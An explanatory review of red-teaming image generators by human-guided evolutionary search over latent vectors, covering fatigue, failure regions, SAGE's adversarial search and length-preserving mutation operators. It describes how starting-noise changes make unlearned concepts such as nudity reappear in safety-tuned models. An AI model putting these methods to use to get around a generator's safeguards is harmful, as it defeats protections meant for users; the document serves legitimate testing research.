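# Human-guided evolutionary search of a generative model's latent space for red-teaming, and the limits set by rater fatigue

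## What interactive evolution, latent spaces and red-teaming are

Interactive evolution is a search method in which a program presents a set of candidates, such as images, shapes or sounds, and a person picks those closest to what they want. The program then combines and alters the picks to make the next set. Artists, designers and engineers have worked this way since the late 1980s. In principle, the same method suits red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for failures in an AI system. The candidates are then inputs to a generative model, and the person picks those whose outputs come closer to a failure.

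Almost no published work uses human-guided evolutionary search of a generative model's latent space for red-teaming. The useful evidence comes from related work: design studies in which people evolved images with a generative model, software testing and security research in which a program ran a similar search without a person, and red-teaming by other methods. Results from one of these areas may not hold in another, so the source of each result matters.

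### Generators and latent vectors

A generator is a trained model that turns a list of numbers, sometimes together with a text prompt, into an output such as an image. The list is called the latent vector. Normally a program draws each number at random from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so every draw gives a different image. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning beforehand. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that they are called "latent" because their effects can be understood only by looking at the resulting image. The latent space is the set of all latent vectors a generator accepts. It has many dimensions, each point in it corresponds to an image, and neighbouring points usually give similar images.

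Much of the research on evolving latent vectors used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a GAN as two networks, a generator and a discriminator, that train in turns. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and training adjusts the generator until its images pass as real. The generator in that study took only 20 numbers as input. Diffusion models, which are newer, start from an array of pure noise and remove the noise step by step. *Diffusion Explorer* (Helbling and Chau, 2025) illustrates this with a cloud of Gaussian points that drifts, over many steps, into the shape of a smiley face. Some diffusion models also add fresh noise at every step, so the picture depends on the added noise as well as the starting noise. In *Diffusion Crossover*, Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) generated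 handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels in 1,000 steps, using more than a million random numbers for each picture.

The search runs over latent vectors rather than images because almost every possible arrangement of pixels is static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, ran the same simple search twice on handwritten digits, once changing pixels and once changing latent numbers. Both runs reached about the same score, but the pixel search ended in an image without any overall structure, while the latent search ended in something that looked like a digit. The two results were compared by eye, and a program did the judging during the search. The point still applies strongly to human judges, because a person can choose among twenty slightly different digits but can't choose sensibly among twenty panels of static.

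### Red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which used it formally as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). A red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

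The usual official definition of red-teaming is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It appears in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, with examples such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, and risks of misuse. Feffer and colleagues find this too vague to act on because it leaves open which failures count, who should look for them and what should be done with the findings. They reviewed six exercises and found three kinds of team: invited experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and language models prompted or trained to attack. They also noticed that some people working under time limits kept returning to the same kind of risk because it was an easy way to get harmful outputs. Someone who always picks the image closest to failing could narrow their search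 in the same way.

Evolutionary search is already used in red-teaming, though mostly without people in the loop. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys systems that evolve text prompts and use a program to judge the results. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a trained attacker model had a higher success rate than human red-teamers on a set of tasks in which the attack is hidden in material that an AI agent reads, but adds in a footnote that this does not make the model better everywhere. Putting a person in the loop therefore has to be justified by the kind of failure sought.

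### Evolution with a person as the judge

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of competing candidates, called a population. In each generation it scores them, keeps the better ones (selection) and makes new candidates from those, either by combining two parents (crossover) or by adding a random change to one candidate (mutation). Suppose a generator took only four numbers, and the two best candidates were (0.4, −1.1, 0.9, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.3, 1.5, −0.6). Crossover might take the first and last numbers from the first parent and the middle two from the second, giving (0.4, 0.3, 1.5, 0.2). Mutation might then change this to (0.5, 0.3, 1.4, 0.2).

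*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) uses the biological terms "genotype" for the code and "phenotype" for what the code produces. In latent-space search, the genotype is the latent vector and the phenotype is the image generated from it. Variation changes the genotypes, usually at random, and selection then acts on the phenotypes, which is not a random process. A person can therefore steer the search by choosing images, without understanding the numbers in the vector.

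An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores candidates with a formula called the fitness function. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), the standard survey of the early field, gives two definitions of interactive evolution. In the narrow definition, evolutionary computation optimises a system using a person's subjective evaluation of the outputs as the fitness value, instead of a formula. The broad definition includes any evolutionary optimisation of a system through an interactive human-machine interface, so it could also cover a program that computes its own scores while a person adjusts the settings. The survey covers almost only work of the narrow kind. The narrow definition is also the relevant one for red-teaming, because the success of that kind of search depends on the person's judgement.

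Interactive evolution uses a person because some qualities are hard to write down as a function. One of Takagi's examples is fitting a hearing aid, where only the wearer can hear which setting is better. Takagi pictures the person as holding a goal in a "psychological space" and reporting how far each output lies from it, while the algorithm searches a different space, that of the parameters. The goal in parameter space is an area rather than a point, because outputs that the person cannot tell apart count as equally good. This suits red-teaming, where any image from a failure region will usually do. A failure region is a connected part of the latent space whose vectors all produce the same kind of failure.

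The case for using a person to guide the search is stronger for some failures than for others. A program can check whether a classifier mislabeled a picture, but it is much harder to write a formula for a face that looks subtly wrong, or for a picture that demeans the people in it. Where a trustworthy automatic score exists, using a person instead is more expensive.

### From biomorphs to latent vectors

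The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind as a teaching aid for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), to show how small selected changes add up. It drew branching, tree-like figures called biomorphs from a handful of numbers, or "genes". Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the first version had nine genes. The screen showed a parent surrounded by its fourteen offspring. The user clicked on one, which moved to the centre and had fourteen offspring of its own. After enough clicks, the figures looked like insects or flowers.

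Sims took the idea into computer graphics, evolving plants from 21 growth parameters and abstract images from whole mathematical expressions, which could grow longer as they mutated. Two years later, in *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993), museum visitors chose among 16 screens by standing on sensors in front of them. Sims pointed out that after five selections, a visitor has followed one of more than a million possible paths (16⁵ = 1,048,576). That count doesn't measure the odds of reaching one particular picture, which are closer to what a red-teamer needs to know.

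The field grew quickly in the 1990s. Takagi's tally, which counts a paper once for each topic it covers, has two entries for the 1980s and 57 for 1999 alone. Graphics and industrial design have the most entries, but the tally also includes robot control, database search and geophysics. *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Pei and Takagi, 2018) reports a database count of 1,267 papers by 2017.

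Throughout these decades, someone had to design the genotype by hand, and a poor design filled the screen with useless candidates. Trained generators removed the need for hand design. Bontrager and colleagues coined the term "latent variable evolution" for evolutionary search over latent vectors. They first used a fingerprint matcher to judge the candidates, and later had people judge them instead, to evolve pictures of shoes and faces. Kumada and colleagues have since extended the approach to diffusion models by evolving the noise. All of the work with people in this line concerns design, with users searching for pictures they wanted, and nobody asked them to make the model fail.

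### Two kinds of target system

The target system is the one whose failures the red-teamer wants to find. When red-teaming uses a generator, there are two possible targets, and each involves a different task.

The generator may itself be the target of red-teaming. A red-teamer might look for latent vectors that make a text-to-image model draw a distorted body, ignore part of the prompt or produce something harmful. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) divides existing methods for red-teaming such models into human, automated and hybrid ones. Interactive evolution would be a hybrid method.

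The generator may instead only supply test inputs for a second system. Kang and colleagues searched a generator's latent space for plausible digits that would confuse an image classifier. The fingerprint search is another example, since it targeted the matcher and not the network that generated the prints. This use is common in software testing, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists several such tools, all of them automatic.

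The distinction matters because the same image can be a success in one task and useless in the other. If the generator is under test, a picture of a hand with seven fingers is a success. If the target is a gesture-recognition system, the picture is close to worthless, because such a hand will never appear in its input and nobody can say what the right answer would have been. In this second task, a find has to be a valid failure, meaning that the input belongs to the domain the system is meant for and people agree on the correct answer. A good generator helps but doesn't guarantee this. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), people inspected generated digits that had already passed an automatic screen and accepted 11 of 25 in the baseline setting.

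The person's job also depends on the target. A red-teamer testing the generator looks at an output and judges whether it is wrong. If the target is a classifier, a program can detect that the label has changed, and the person judges whether the image is a fair test. Interactive evolution is better suited to testing generators, because the search then relies on a visual judgment that no formula makes.

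### One round with twenty images

Suppose a red-teamer suspects that a text-to-image model draws hands badly when people hold things. They fix the prompt, say "a nurse holding a cup", and the program picks 20 latent vectors at random. The model turns each vector into an image, and the program shows the 20 images in a grid.

Most of the images are fine. In one, two fingers seem to run together at the tips. In another the thumb is oddly long, and in a third the cup's handle passes through the palm. None of these flaws would be worth reporting, but the red-teamer selects all three images because they are closer to the failure they are looking for, and asks for the next generation. The program keeps the three vectors, fills most of the remaining places by crossing and mutating them, and perhaps adds a couple of new random vectors so that the search does not narrow too early. The model then generates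 the new images. With luck, one of them combines the fused fingers with the long thumb and looks worse than either parent. The red-teamer keeps selecting until a hand is plainly malformed or they run out of patience.

If the target were a classifier, the screen would also have to show its label and confidence for each picture, and the red-teamer would favour pictures that still look ordinary but lower the classifier's confidence.

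The round works only if a slightly wrong hand lies close to a badly wrong one in latent space and the red-teamer can see the slight error. If the failure comes without warning signs, the red-teamer has no reason to prefer any of 20 faultless images over the others, and the evolution is no better than drawing vectors at random.

### Fatigue, noisy judgement and slow convergence

Fatigue is the best known of the problems that interactive evolution has had since people began using it. A person can't score candidates for as long as a program can, and Pei and Takagi still call this the main issue of the field. Dull material makes fatigue worse. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), a study of evolving video-game levels, describes users' frustration with many low-quality candidates as a typical problem. For a red-teamer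 looking for faults in the generator itself, the low-quality candidates are the images without faults, which are almost all that a well-built generator produces.

People are also inconsistent. Takagi observes that a person's ratings of the same image fluctuate over time, even when they try to keep to one scale. He was not very worried by this, citing simulations in which evolutionary search coped well with realistic fluctuation. Pei and Takagi seem more cautious, warning that an algorithm sensitive to noise will perform badly with human scores unless something filters them. This is a particular concern in red-teaming, because after seeing many mangled hands, a rater may well start to see a mildly odd one as normal.

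The remaining difficulty is that the search converges slowly and needs more generations than a person can supply. Sims reports that ordinary genetic algorithms use 100 to 1,000 or more candidates per generation, while his own interactive work used 20 to 40. Takagi puts the usual limit for a human user at 10 or 20 generations. A person who rates 20 images in each of 20 generations rates 400 in total, fewer than a large automatic search evaluates in its first generation.

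These problems make each other worse. Asking for every judgement twice would make the scores more reliable, but it would also halve the number of generations a person can rate before tiring. Red-teaming often requires more searching than design work does. A designer can stop at the first image they like, but a red-teamer who has found one failure usually wants to find other kinds, and each may require a new search from the beginning.

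## Choosing the latent space and the failure to look for

A red-teamer who can collect only a few hundred judgements should check three things before starting. The first is that they can set the latent vector themselves. The second is that the failure fills a region of the latent space, because the search has no way to home in on a single isolated point. The third is that the outputs around that region look partly wrong, like the nurse's slightly fused fingers. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether failures fill regions, but very little on whether the outputs around them look partly wrong.

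### Access to the latent vector

Anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion, can give it any latent vector, but users of commercial services mostly can't. OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for the company's image interface, lists settings for the prompt, size, quality, background and number of images, but not for a latent vector or a seed. A seed is a whole number that determines a program's random draws. Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* describes a seed setting for the Imagen models. The setting accepts any value from 1 to 2,147,483,647 and works only if the user switches off the digital watermark.

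A seed is a poor substitute for a latent vector because even adjacent seeds, such as 41 and 42, give noise as unrelated as any two fresh draws. A seed halfway between two parents therefore inherits nothing from either. A red-teamer who controls only the seed can sample at random and reproduce a find, but can't mutate or recombine it. *SC-Pro* (2025), a defence against attacks on image generators, assumes that ordinary users can't control the noise at all. Searching latent vectors is therefore work for the developer, testers it gives access to, and anyone testing an open-weight model. The finds may still matter to ordinary users, who can land in the same region by chance.

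A tester needs less access when the generator only supplies test inputs for another system. Merabishvili and colleagues used ready-made StyleGAN2 generators to make pictures for separate image classifiers. They needed the generators' latent vectors but only the predicted classes and confidences from the classifiers. A tester can use an open generator to examine a closed target in the same way.

Language models are harder to search this way, even for people who have the weights. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer of 500 tokens uses 500 random draws, and changing an early draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones. No fixed-length list of numbers represents the whole answer, and similar lists of draws need not give similar answers. Even with a fixed seed, Google's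 language models repeat a response only on a best-effort basis, according to the documentation for LangChain, a software library.

The usual substitute for a latent space is the prompt, but text has no natural small step, because replacing one word can leave the answer unchanged or change it completely. A tester with access to the weights could instead search the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens, but most embeddings don't correspond to anything a user could type. A tester could also describe each prompt by a few settings, such as topic, tone and length of conversation, and have a program write the prompt from them. This space is compact, but the genotype is again designed by hand, and the search can only find failures that the chosen settings can express.

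### How large the spaces are

Bontrager and colleagues' GAN takes only 20 numbers as input. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, takes 512, and Stable Diffusion starts from a 64 by 64 by 4 array, or 16,384 numbers. A larger space generally takes longer to search, though much depends on how many of the numbers affect the failure.

A diffusion model has no single obvious latent space. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several things that people call by that name: the starting noise, the representation of the text, the internal layers, and the compressed image just before the last network decodes it into pixels. Two of the paper's criteria are useful here. Density means that any point from the space's distribution gives an ordinary image, and relevance means that a change in the space visibly changes the image. The starting noise is the natural choice for red-teaming because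 a service draws it afresh for each request. It works best with samplers that add no further noise during generation.

### Legitimate latent vectors

A generator will accept vectors that would never occur in use. Setting every number to a thousand will produce rubbish, but developers don't need to fix that. A latent vector is legitimate if a user could plausibly sample it.

One property to check is a latent vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. When each number comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its square is 1 on average. The squares of n numbers therefore add up to about n, and the length is close to √n, or about 4.5 for 20 numbers, 22.6 for 512 and 128 for 16,384. The typical deviation is about 0.7 at any of these sizes, so almost all draws of 16,384 numbers lie in a thin shell around the origin, with lengths between 126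 and 130. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, blended latent vectors of a Stable Diffusion model and rescaled every blend to keep it on this shell. Crossover and mutation can also change the length, which the search loop has to allow for.

A vector with 128 in one place and zeros everywhere else has the right length, but random sampling will never produce it. Tests for outliers therefore look at how the numbers are distributed. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which sorts the numbers and compares them with the values that a Gaussian sample of the same size should give. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this poor if the numbers are Gaussian. They counted a vector as an outlier when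 the p-value fell below 0.05, and also set limits of 0.05 for the mean and 1.05 for the variance.

A cut-off of 0.05 rejects about 5% of genuine draws. The limits on mean and variance suit long vectors, since the mean of 16,384 Gaussian numbers is rarely more than 0.02 from zero, but they would reject most genuine vectors of 20 numbers. The tests also ignore order, which matters in a diffusion model because each number belongs to a place in the picture. Sorting a genuine vector from its smallest number to its largest leaves all three results unchanged, but it produces noise that shades smoothly from one corner of the picture to the other, which almost never happens by chance. A tester should therefore also check that numbers at neighbouring places are uncorrelated.

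The outputs users can draw also depend on the product. Many GANs run with truncation, which pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄ by the rule w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where a smaller ψ means a stronger pull. In Merabishvili and colleagues' software tests, people accepted 20 of 25 screened digits at ψ = 0.6, up from 11 without truncation, but the accepted digits were less varied. That loss of variety is reasonable for someone who wants fair test inputs for a classifier. A tester whose target is the generator should keep the truncation that users get, since a stronger pull would hide the faults.

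### Evidence that failures form regions

The most direct evidence comes from SAGE, Liu and colleagues' search system. A program did all the searching and people only checked the results, so the study provides information about the latent space but not about how raters would cope with guiding the search.

SAGE starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and a random latent vector. A group of image classifiers estimates the probability that the resulting picture contains the object. The program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each number in the vector to lower that estimate. Each step shifts the numbers by at most 0.05. The search can take up to 500 steps, and no number may end up more than 1 from its starting value.

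The gradient fades as the program traces it back through the many denoising steps, so Liu and colleagues also fed the change to the vector into an intermediate step, then removed this shortcut before making the final picture. To reduce false alarms, in which the classifiers miss a cat that is plainly there, they added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects. In a comparison of 40 searches each, people confirmed 77.5% of the finds, up from 32.5%.

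Seven students checked the images. Three of them scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The main experiment used 20 common objects and 512 repeats. The comparison method was projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient without the shortcut.

| Generator | Search | Failures by automatic score | Failures confirmed by people | Outlier vectors |
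|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Plain gradient | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Plain gradient | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the plain gradient search looked fairly successful until people examined the pictures. Liu and colleagues put the share of its searches that ended in a confirmed failure from a legitimate vector at 3.1%, and the same calculation gives about 70% for SAGE. SAGE's 12.7% outlier rate is also better than it looks, because about 5% of genuine draws would fail the Shapiro–Wilk test. The gap between 64.3% and 12.5% is a good reason to have people check the finds but a weaker reason to have them guide the search, because better classifiers closed most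 of the gap for a question as simple as whether the picture contains a cat.

The search found two kinds of failure in the latent space. Some vectors produced distorted images that people could not recognise, even when the classifiers labelled them with high confidence. Others produced natural-looking scenes without the requested object, often showing the background where it would normally appear.

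Liu and colleagues tested whether the distorted images came from isolated points. They started at a failing vector and widened the allowed range of each number until the vector became an outlier or the failure went away. Vectors from inside the resulting box gave similar distorted images, with other prompts too. The failures therefore occupy connected regions, at least around the vectors that SAGE found.

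Knowing that such a region is connected tells us little about how often a user would land in it. Liu and colleagues point out that the region has a non-zero probability, but so does any box, however unlikely. If a box covered 99% of the usual values of each of 16,384 numbers, a random vector would fall inside it with a probability of 0.99 to the power 16,384, which is less than one in 10⁷¹. The true region may be far larger than this box, and random sampling did produce distorted images as well.

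Liu and colleagues measured how often objects were missing by generating 5,000 images for each of five brittle categories: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. With random latent vectors, the object was missing from 2.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE. The categories came from a list of those on which SAGE succeeded fastest, so these rates are not typical of the models.

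At such rates a red-teamer hardly needs evolution. A first screen of 20 random images has a 42% chance of containing at least one failure at the lowest rate and an 85% chance at the middle rate. Evolution becomes useful when failures are so rare that several screens of random images show none.

### Does the starting noise still matter?

SAGE's target models date from 2021 to 2023 and are now of historical interest. Later work shows that the starting noise still influences failures, but the strength of that influence varies more from model to model.

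Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, used the same five seeds to prompt Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed produced the correct number in 41.0% of its 480 images, and the worst in 28.3%. For kinds of object outside the first set, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Each seed tended to put objects in the same places, and objects were often missing when the layout crowded them into a small area.

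Safety failures can depend on the starting noise too. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to stop it producing a concept such as nudity. They took prompts that did not produce the concept with the benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the noise. The concept came back in up to 55% of generations, depending on the unlearning method. A test with one seed per prompt would have passed those prompts as safe.

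Koma and colleagues also mapped a classifier's confidence over 4,000 noise vectors and found peaks where the concept survived. This is consistent with failure regions, but it is weaker evidence than SAGE's boxes. The map projects thousands of dimensions onto two and interpolates smoothly between points, which can make scattered failures look like connected regions. The experiments mostly used older Stable Diffusion models. At the higher failure rates, random draws would again be enough to find failures.

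Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026) report in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* that bad seeds persist in two more recent models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Hunyuan-DiT. The images look convincing at first, and their errors in structure, layout or detail become visible only on closer inspection. The average effect of seed choice seems to have shrunk. On one set of prompts, their seed selection raised an automatic preference score by 0.04 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but by only 0.0005 for Hunyuan-DiT. The automatic scores may miss the errors that are visible only on close inspection. That would favour a human judge, who would then have to examine each image more carefully.

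One result seems to point the other way. *VisualPrompter* (2025) compared five seeds on two newer image generators and found that the choice made almost no difference to benchmark scores. But those scores were averages over more than a thousand prompts, and a seed that works badly for one prompt may work well for another. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) notes that some starting noises follow a given prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it even under strong guidance. A red-teamer normally fixes one prompt, so the variation between seeds on that prompt matters more than the average across prompts.

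Some current models barely respond to the noise. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, show that FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image model, gives nearly the same picture each time for "a portrait photo of a woman". The problem also affects distilled models, which learn to imitate a slower model while using only a few generation steps. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) warns that different seeds may give highly similar images in these models. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, over eight seeds, one prompt about a hanging plant had a diversity score of 0.607 in a 50-step video generator and 0.247 in its 4-step copy.

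In a model like that, evolving the latent noise vector is mostly wasted effort. If the prompt triggers a failure, the failure will probably show in many of the first images. If it doesn't, changing the prompt is more promising than changing the noise.

### Near misses and the choice of failure

No study in this line tested whether people can see a failure coming. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Lobashev and colleagues generated 60,000 images from each of three flat slices through the latent space of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. Each slice divided into areas where the images changed gradually. At the borders between areas, a change of about 0.00001 in the mixing weights could turn a mountain into a lion, and magnifying a border showed the same ragged pattern at smaller scales. If a failure has a border like this, images just outside it may show no sign of it. Adding a little randomness to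 the sampler blurred the borders in one of their measurements, but the same latent vector then no longer produces exactly the same image.

Distances and directions in the latent space are also unreliable. In *PolyGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a design tool that lets people steer StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL by adding the difference between two examples to a latent vector. They treat this as an approximation that holds only locally and varies with the model, so a change that makes one hand worse may do nothing to another.

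Missing objects may be a promising failure to look for, even though an object is either there or not, which suggests a sudden change. Li and colleagues linked lost objects to crowded layouts, which are visible beforehand, so a red-teamer could select pictures in which the objects are small and pressed together. Zhang and colleagues found that, for a prompt about a kitten, the model's attention to the word "kitten" separated good seeds from bad ones early in the denoising. A tool could show a measure of that attention beside each image, but once such a measure predicts the failure well, a program can do the selecting.

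The missing object can also be hard to bring back, as expected if the failure region is broad. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo, a few-step model, to make its images differ more from one another. With one measure of difference, a surfboard missing at the start stayed missing. That measure did not reward adding a surfboard, so the example shows only that the failure can persist through considerable changes to the noise.

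A red-teamer can test a candidate failure with one screen of images. They take the worst image from some random draws and make 20 variants whose vectors lie progressively further from the original, all of legitimate length. If the flaw fades over several images, a person has something to select. If it disappears at the first small step, the failure is close to an isolated point. If it stays strong and then vanishes all at once, the failure occupies a region, but images outside that region don't show whether the search is getting closer. Random draws or an automatic search would then be a better use of the time.

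## Building the search loop

A red-teamer who can set the latent vectors and is looking for a failure that develops gradually still needs a program that turns their picks into new candidates. Bontrager and colleagues described a simple one, Deep Interactive Evolution, in 2018. Most of it works for red-teaming, but its mutation method has to change because it slowly pushes vectors away from any that a user could sample. The instruction to the rater also has to change.

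### The loop of Deep Interactive Evolution

The program draws 20 latent vectors of 20 Gaussian numbers each, and the generator turns them into 20 images. The user clicks on as many images as they like, without ranking or scoring them. They also set a slider for the strength of mutation, s, which runs from 0 to 1. The program then builds the next generation:

1. It copies the vectors of the selected images.
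2. It reserves two places for fresh random vectors, so that the user keeps seeing new features.
3. It fills the remaining places with children. For each child it picks two parents at random from the selection, then flips a coin for each of the 20 numbers to decide which parent supplies it. This is uniform crossover.
4. For every child, and for every copied vector too, it flips one more coin. On heads it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to all 20 numbers. On tails it leaves the vector alone.

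If the user selects three images, the next screen has those three (possibly mutated), 15 children and two newcomers. The published pseudocode has an error in the line that counts the newcomers. It takes the larger of two numbers where it should take the smaller, so it would add 17 newcomers instead of two.

The coin flip in step 4 also applies to the selected images, so the best picture on the screen has a 50% chance of changing before the user sees it again.

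The program also wastes places on duplicates. In *Deep Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a short early account of the system, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues explain that it samples parents with replacement, so both parents of a child can be the same image. If a user selects only one image, 17 children start as copies of it and about half of them are not mutated, so on average nine of the next 20 images, including the parent, will be identical. Because a red-teamer can make only a few hundred judgements, the program should mutate every child whose two parents are the same.

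### What sixteen volunteers managed

Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to practise on chairs and then recreate two targets, using at least ten generations for each. The first target was a shoe from a list of pictures the system had generated, and the second was a face of the volunteer's choosing, which could be their own. The volunteers went through 12.7 generations on average, or about 250 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their success at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces.

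Afterwards each volunteer looked through all their selections in random order and chose the best. On average, the best shoe came 56% of the way through the run and the best face 79%. Choosing at random among ten generations would give an average of 55%, so the later shoes were probably no better than the early ones. Many volunteers also said they had found their shoe within a few generations. But the faces were still improving when most people stopped.

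The shoe task resembles red-teaming in that the generator could certainly produce the target, just as it can produce any failure that has a region in its latent space. Unlike red-teamers, though, the volunteers knew exactly which picture they wanted. Nobody knew whether the generator could produce the target faces, and people are fussier about faces than about shoes, so the gap between the shoe and face ratings may have little to do with the search. The study had no comparison group looking through 250 random images, so the contribution of the evolution is unknown.

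Three strategies emerged without any prompting:

- More than half of the volunteers collected distinct traits. They kept one image for its hair and another for its face shape, then waited for crossover to combine them.
- A quarter selected whatever looked most like the target overall. Half of this group picked a single image each time and relied on the mutation slider.
- Two people worked on one trait at a time, breeding variants of it until one of them also had a second trait they wanted.

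Bontrager and colleagues did not test which strategy worked best. Collecting traits should suit failures that consist of several flaws, such as fused fingers and an overlong thumb. It is less useful when the failure is a missing object.

Besides producing duplicates, picking a single image can make the search lose variety early. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, ran automatic searches over the noise of diffusion models and found that their genetic algorithm lost variety early. The spread of scores also shrank faster when the algorithm selected more strictly, and a user who keeps one parent per generation is selecting as strictly as possible.

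The volunteers most often asked for a way to keep their best images, called elitism, and a button to redraw the random ones. Without elitism, people were reluctant to take risks. The level-design tool in *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* provides both features. It copies the selected parents unchanged, and its "Randomize" button replaces only the items the user has marked. *MindPilot* (2026), a system that evolves images using a viewer's brain signals, also keeps both parents and adds candidates that no earlier round has used.

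A red-teaming tool should also have both features. Unchanged parents take up a few places on the screen, but the red-teamer can compare the children with them. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the hands are getting worse.

### Why the vectors drift

Bontrager and colleagues noticed more artifacts in images the longer people evolved them. They suspected that crossover and mutation were producing vectors unlike those the generator had trained on. Mutation does produce such vectors, but uniform crossover doesn't seem to.

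Jajal and colleagues prove that crossover between two independent random parents gives a child with the same distribution as a fresh draw. Each number in the child comes from one parent or the other with probability ½. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most x, then the probability that the child's number is at most x is ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x) = Φ(x). The program flips a separate coin for each number, so the result holds for the whole child. The proof doesn't cover selected parents, because they are not independent random draws. Even with selected parents, crossover doesn't lengthen vectors over time, because the child's squared length is on average midway between those of its parents.

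Mutation by addition lengthens the vectors. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s raises the variance of each number by s². The program mutates half of the vectors, so the variance rises by an average of s²/2 per generation, or 0.125 with the slider at 0.5. After ten generations, the variance has gone from 1 to 2.25, and the typical length has grown by a factor of √2.25 = 1.5. For vectors of 20 numbers, the length grows from about 4.5 to 6.7, which only about one random draw in a thousand would reach. With the slider at its maximum, the vectors would be 2.4 times their normal length after ten generations.

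These figures ignore selection, which could slow the drift or speed it up. A designer's choices probably slow it, because overlong vectors tend to give images with artifacts, which designers avoid. A red-teamer looking for malformed hands would favour vectors long enough to break the generator, and after ten generations might have collected many faults that no user will ever encounter.

Blending parents by plain averaging has the opposite problem and makes the vector too short. At the midpoint of two independent vectors, each number has a variance of ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the length shrinks by a factor of √2. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) derives this factor and points out the mismatch with the vectors used in training. For a vector of 16,384 numbers, the length falls from 128 to about 91, far outside the normal range.

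The effect on images can be drastic. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) took 1,250 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same kind of object, and ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to find their latent vectors. They then blended the vectors in each pair, generated images from the blends, and asked a classifier to name the object. It was right for 3.9% of the images from straight-line blends and 64.6% of those from blends that preserved the vectors' length. A red-teaming tool that didn't correct for the factor of √2 would report hundreds of failures, nearly all caused by its own blending method.

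### Operators that preserve length

*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) proposed spherical interpolation as the remedy for blending. The child moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If θ is the angle between parents A and B, and t runs from 0 at A to 1 at B, the child is

[sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] A + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] B.

Two unrelated latent vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so averaging two of equal length gives a child that is shorter by a factor of about √2. Spherical interpolation restores the length by giving each parent a weight of about 0.71 at the midpoint instead of 0.5. If the parents differ in length, the path between them can bulge outwards, as *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) shows. The program can fix this by rescaling each child to a length between those of its parents.

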